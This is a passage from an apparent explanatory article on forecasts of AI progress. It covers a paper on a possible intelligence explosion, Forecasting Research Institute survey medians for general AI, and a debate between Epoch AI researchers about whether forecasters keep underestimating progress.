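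Eth and Davidson, who made some of the earlier estimates, helped write the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm those estimates. But it does show that senior people at competing companies and universities will put their names to the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They describe the evidence as mixed and acknowledge that a precise definition of such an explosion "remains an area for future work". They want companies to report how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve, so that governments can detect the start of an explosion.

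### Forecasts that keep moving

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a more cautious picture. The institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, business leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as general AI, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

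Those dates may be too late. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AI Impacts' respondents have also given an earlier date in each survey since 2016.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and had cut his estimate of the time until AI can do any remote job from 40 years to 30. In a recorded conversation, his colleague Matthew Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way". A forecaster who sees that his revisions all go in the same direction should make the next one now.

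Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to establish a bias. He also thought that most jobs depend on planning and common sense, and that AI had improved much more slowly at these than at mathematics. His example was a version of Claude that took about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on many guides to the game. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, which weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because most of the tests involve software.

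Forecasters can badly underestimate progress even without a sudden jump. Anyone who had expected Epoch's index to keep rising at its old rate would have made that mistake.
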